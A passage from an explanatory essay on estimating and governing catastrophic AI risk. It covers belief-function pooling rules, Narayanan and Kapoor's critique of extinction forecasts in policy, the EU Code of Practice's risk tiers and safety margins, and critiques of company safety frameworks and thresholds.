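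| What the rest of each answer means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

So the same two answers can give a Belief of 3% or 32% and a Plausibility of 4.2% or 100%. The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule treats the experts as independent sources, each with evidence against a catastrophe. If both have read the same papers, the rule counts that evidence twice. For such cases, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which would give about 17%.

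A well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh shows how strange the results can be. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. They agree on nothing else, so Dempster's rule concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour. Yager's rule gives almost total ignorance, although both doctors think a tumour very unlikely. (Bayes' theorem also gives the tumour if each doctor has completely ruled out the other's diagnosis, so the inputs share the blame.)

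Lohn calls the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results an important shortcoming. He also concedes that experts may state Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probabilities, with which they have more practice. This would be hard to check, because a Belief of 0.1% with a Plausibility of 99.7% is compatible with almost anything that happens.

His practical recommendation is more modest than the mathematics and easier to defend. He says policymakers should keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. The answers would help them judge whether research is likely to change the estimate, even if they never calculate a triplet.

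### Should extinction probabilities guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reissued in October 2026. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic.

The first is induction from similar past events. Car insurers can do this because they have records of many similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by about 20%. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

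The second is deduction from a reliable theory. This partly works for asteroid impacts, because physics describes how asteroids move, but no comparable theory describes how AI and society will develop. That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor say don't come from any validated model or method. Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, which supports this criticism.

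Their other argument is political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, especially if the costs fall unevenly. A ban on releasing models openly, for example, would hurt companies and users who benefit from open models. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a government can justify such a restriction with a risk estimate that reasonable people can reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using extinction forecasts as a basis for public policy. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and they accept that the forecasts may help companies. They consider numerical forecasts good in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel.

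The strongest published arguments against the essay weren't written as replies to it. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer say that risk managers should put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and then update it. They were writing about AI companies, which they accuse of assuming that any risk outside their frameworks is small enough to ignore, but the same reasoning applies to governments. A government that declines to estimate a risk is still making a choice, because if it does nothing, it is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost of doing something.

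Suppose, for example, that a policy would cut the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe by a tenth, and that a government counts the catastrophe as a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. Both figures are invented, and $100 trillion is very low for the end of civilisation. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the skeptics' 0.12% is about 0.0016% a year and the concerned group's 20% is about 0.3%. The policy would then be worth up to about $160 million a year on the skeptics' estimate and $29 billion on the concerned group's.

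Both groups should support the policy if it costs $100 million a year and reject it if it costs $50 billion, so in either case the government doesn't need to know who is right. In between, the decision depends on the estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor call unreliable, and the reply doesn't make it more reliable. The decision depends just as much on the value placed on the catastrophe. If the government counted it as a hundred times worse, the skeptics' estimate alone would justify spending $16 billion a year.

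Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against burdensome policies that depend on one group's estimate. It is weaker against measures that impose little burden, and against policies whose other benefits justify them without any estimate of extinction risk. Their political point also applies to very low estimates, since people who reasonably reject such an estimate could object that a government exposes them to danger by relying on it.

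The columnist Tim Harford, writing in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, asked whether exchanging estimates of doom starts serious conversations about regulating AI or helps people avoid them. He recalled a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but failed to ask what kind of machine would provide it. Harford saw more promise in AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses, from which people might learn something about larger ones.

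### What the EU Code requires

European rules require the companies that build the most advanced models to estimate risks, but not necessarily in numbers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these companies a way to comply with the EU AI Act. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the Code as voluntary. Their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the text, says they expected the relevant obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

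A provider that signs must use state-of-the-art methods to model each systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale risk from the most capable models) and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a probability distribution, a label such as "moderate" or "critical", or a matrix that combines ratings such as "unlikely" and "high" impact. None of the rules for the $20 million safeguard could work with such labels, because "unlikely" could mean a 1% or a 15% chance.

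The provider then compares each risk with tiers that it has defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Using risk estimates in the tiers is optional, so a company could estimate a risk carefully and still decide on release by a capability threshold alone. CSET points out that providers choose how much risk is acceptable, but have to set that level beforehand and so can't adjust it just before a release.

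The provider must also add a safety margin. The European Commission lists factors the margin must allow for, including later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that people get around, but it gives no formula or minimum size.

Suppose a tier begins when a model solves 50% of a set of attack tasks, and a new model solves 76 of 200, or 38%. The 95% interval runs from 32% to 45%. If earlier models typically gained 8 percentage points after release from better tools and prompts, adding this to the upper end gives 53%, so a cautious provider would treat the tier as reached.

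Adding a margin can also count the same uncertainty twice. In the release example, the 10% probability already included everything the developer didn't know, and the break-even probability already reflected the costs of both mistakes. Adding a margin would make the developer delay models it should release. A margin makes sense for anything the estimate leaves out, so providers should say which uncertainties the estimate already includes. The Code nearly requires this. Providers must explain their uncertainties and assumptions, justify why the risk is acceptable, describe the margin, and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. They must not proceed until the risk is acceptable.

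### Do company frameworks claim too much confidence?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined published frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated between December 2023 and March 2025. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. The series presents its contributors' own views, not the institute's.

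They mainly criticize the frameworks for treating what a company has found as all there is to find. A test shows the least a model can do, since someone may later get it to do more, but companies often treat the result as the most it can do. The three researchers illustrate this by adding missing words to the companies' sentences, so that models that "pose" a risk become models that the company *assesses* to pose one.

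They propose that companies estimate four things: the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance of failing to detect it, the chance that safeguards prove inadequate, and the total risk that remains. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability on the company's list. Tests detect 80% of such cases, and safeguards then fail 10% of the time. That leaves a 0.8% risk from detected capabilities. Undetected ones add 2% if the company applies no safeguards to them. If dangers missing from the list add another 1%, the total is 3.8%, nearly five times the risk from detected capabilities alone.

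Collman and colleagues' clearest example is persuasion. Anthropic said in its policy that it didn't yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments, but also promised a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that a company can justify leaving out a danger by supporting a claim that its risk is below a stated percentage, but not by saying that it doesn't understand the danger.

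This criticism seems right about the frameworks' structure. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection doesn't excuse the companies, because it concerns public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help private decisions. The essay is less convincing about motives. It suggests that companies avoid numbers because honest ones would show that their work is reckless, but its evidence is mostly that they have an incentive to do so. It also asserts, without giving a probability, that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence at the current level of understanding. By the essay's own standard, that claim needs a number and an explanation too.

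### Unresolved questions about thresholds

Marta Ziosi, who was a vice-chair for the Code's safety chapter, and colleagues reviewed the open problems in February 2026. They found that developers often leave out safety margins, and that some treat a threshold as a point at which to stop while others treat it as a trigger for stronger protection. Outsiders therefore can't easily compare two companies' decisions, even when both say that a model is below its threshold.

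Developers also increasingly measure marginal risk, the extra risk compared with some baseline. The baseline may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline moves with every release, total risk can grow unnoticed. Suppose each new model adds no more than 20% to the risk from the best one already available. No single release looks alarming, but after ten the risk could be about six times as high. A fixed baseline would show the increase, but companies haven't agreed on one.

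How to combine different risks is also unclear. Suppose a model has five independent ways of causing a $300 million loss, each with a probability of 1.5%. Each probability is well below the 6.7% at which delay becomes the better choice, but together they give a 7.3% chance of at least one loss. The developer should therefore delay if that would prevent all five. Under most frameworks, developers judge risks separately and would miss this. The Code also requires a judgement on the overall risk, but sets no method for reaching it.

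Adding up harms is harder when they have no common unit, as with financial losses, deaths and violations of rights. Some older industries accept a new risk if the operator reduces risk elsewhere by at least as much. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether such methods work for advanced AI, and they leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. They also warn that cost–benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to quantify. A developer that releases a model without a formal comparison of this kind has still accepted the harms in exchange for the benefits.
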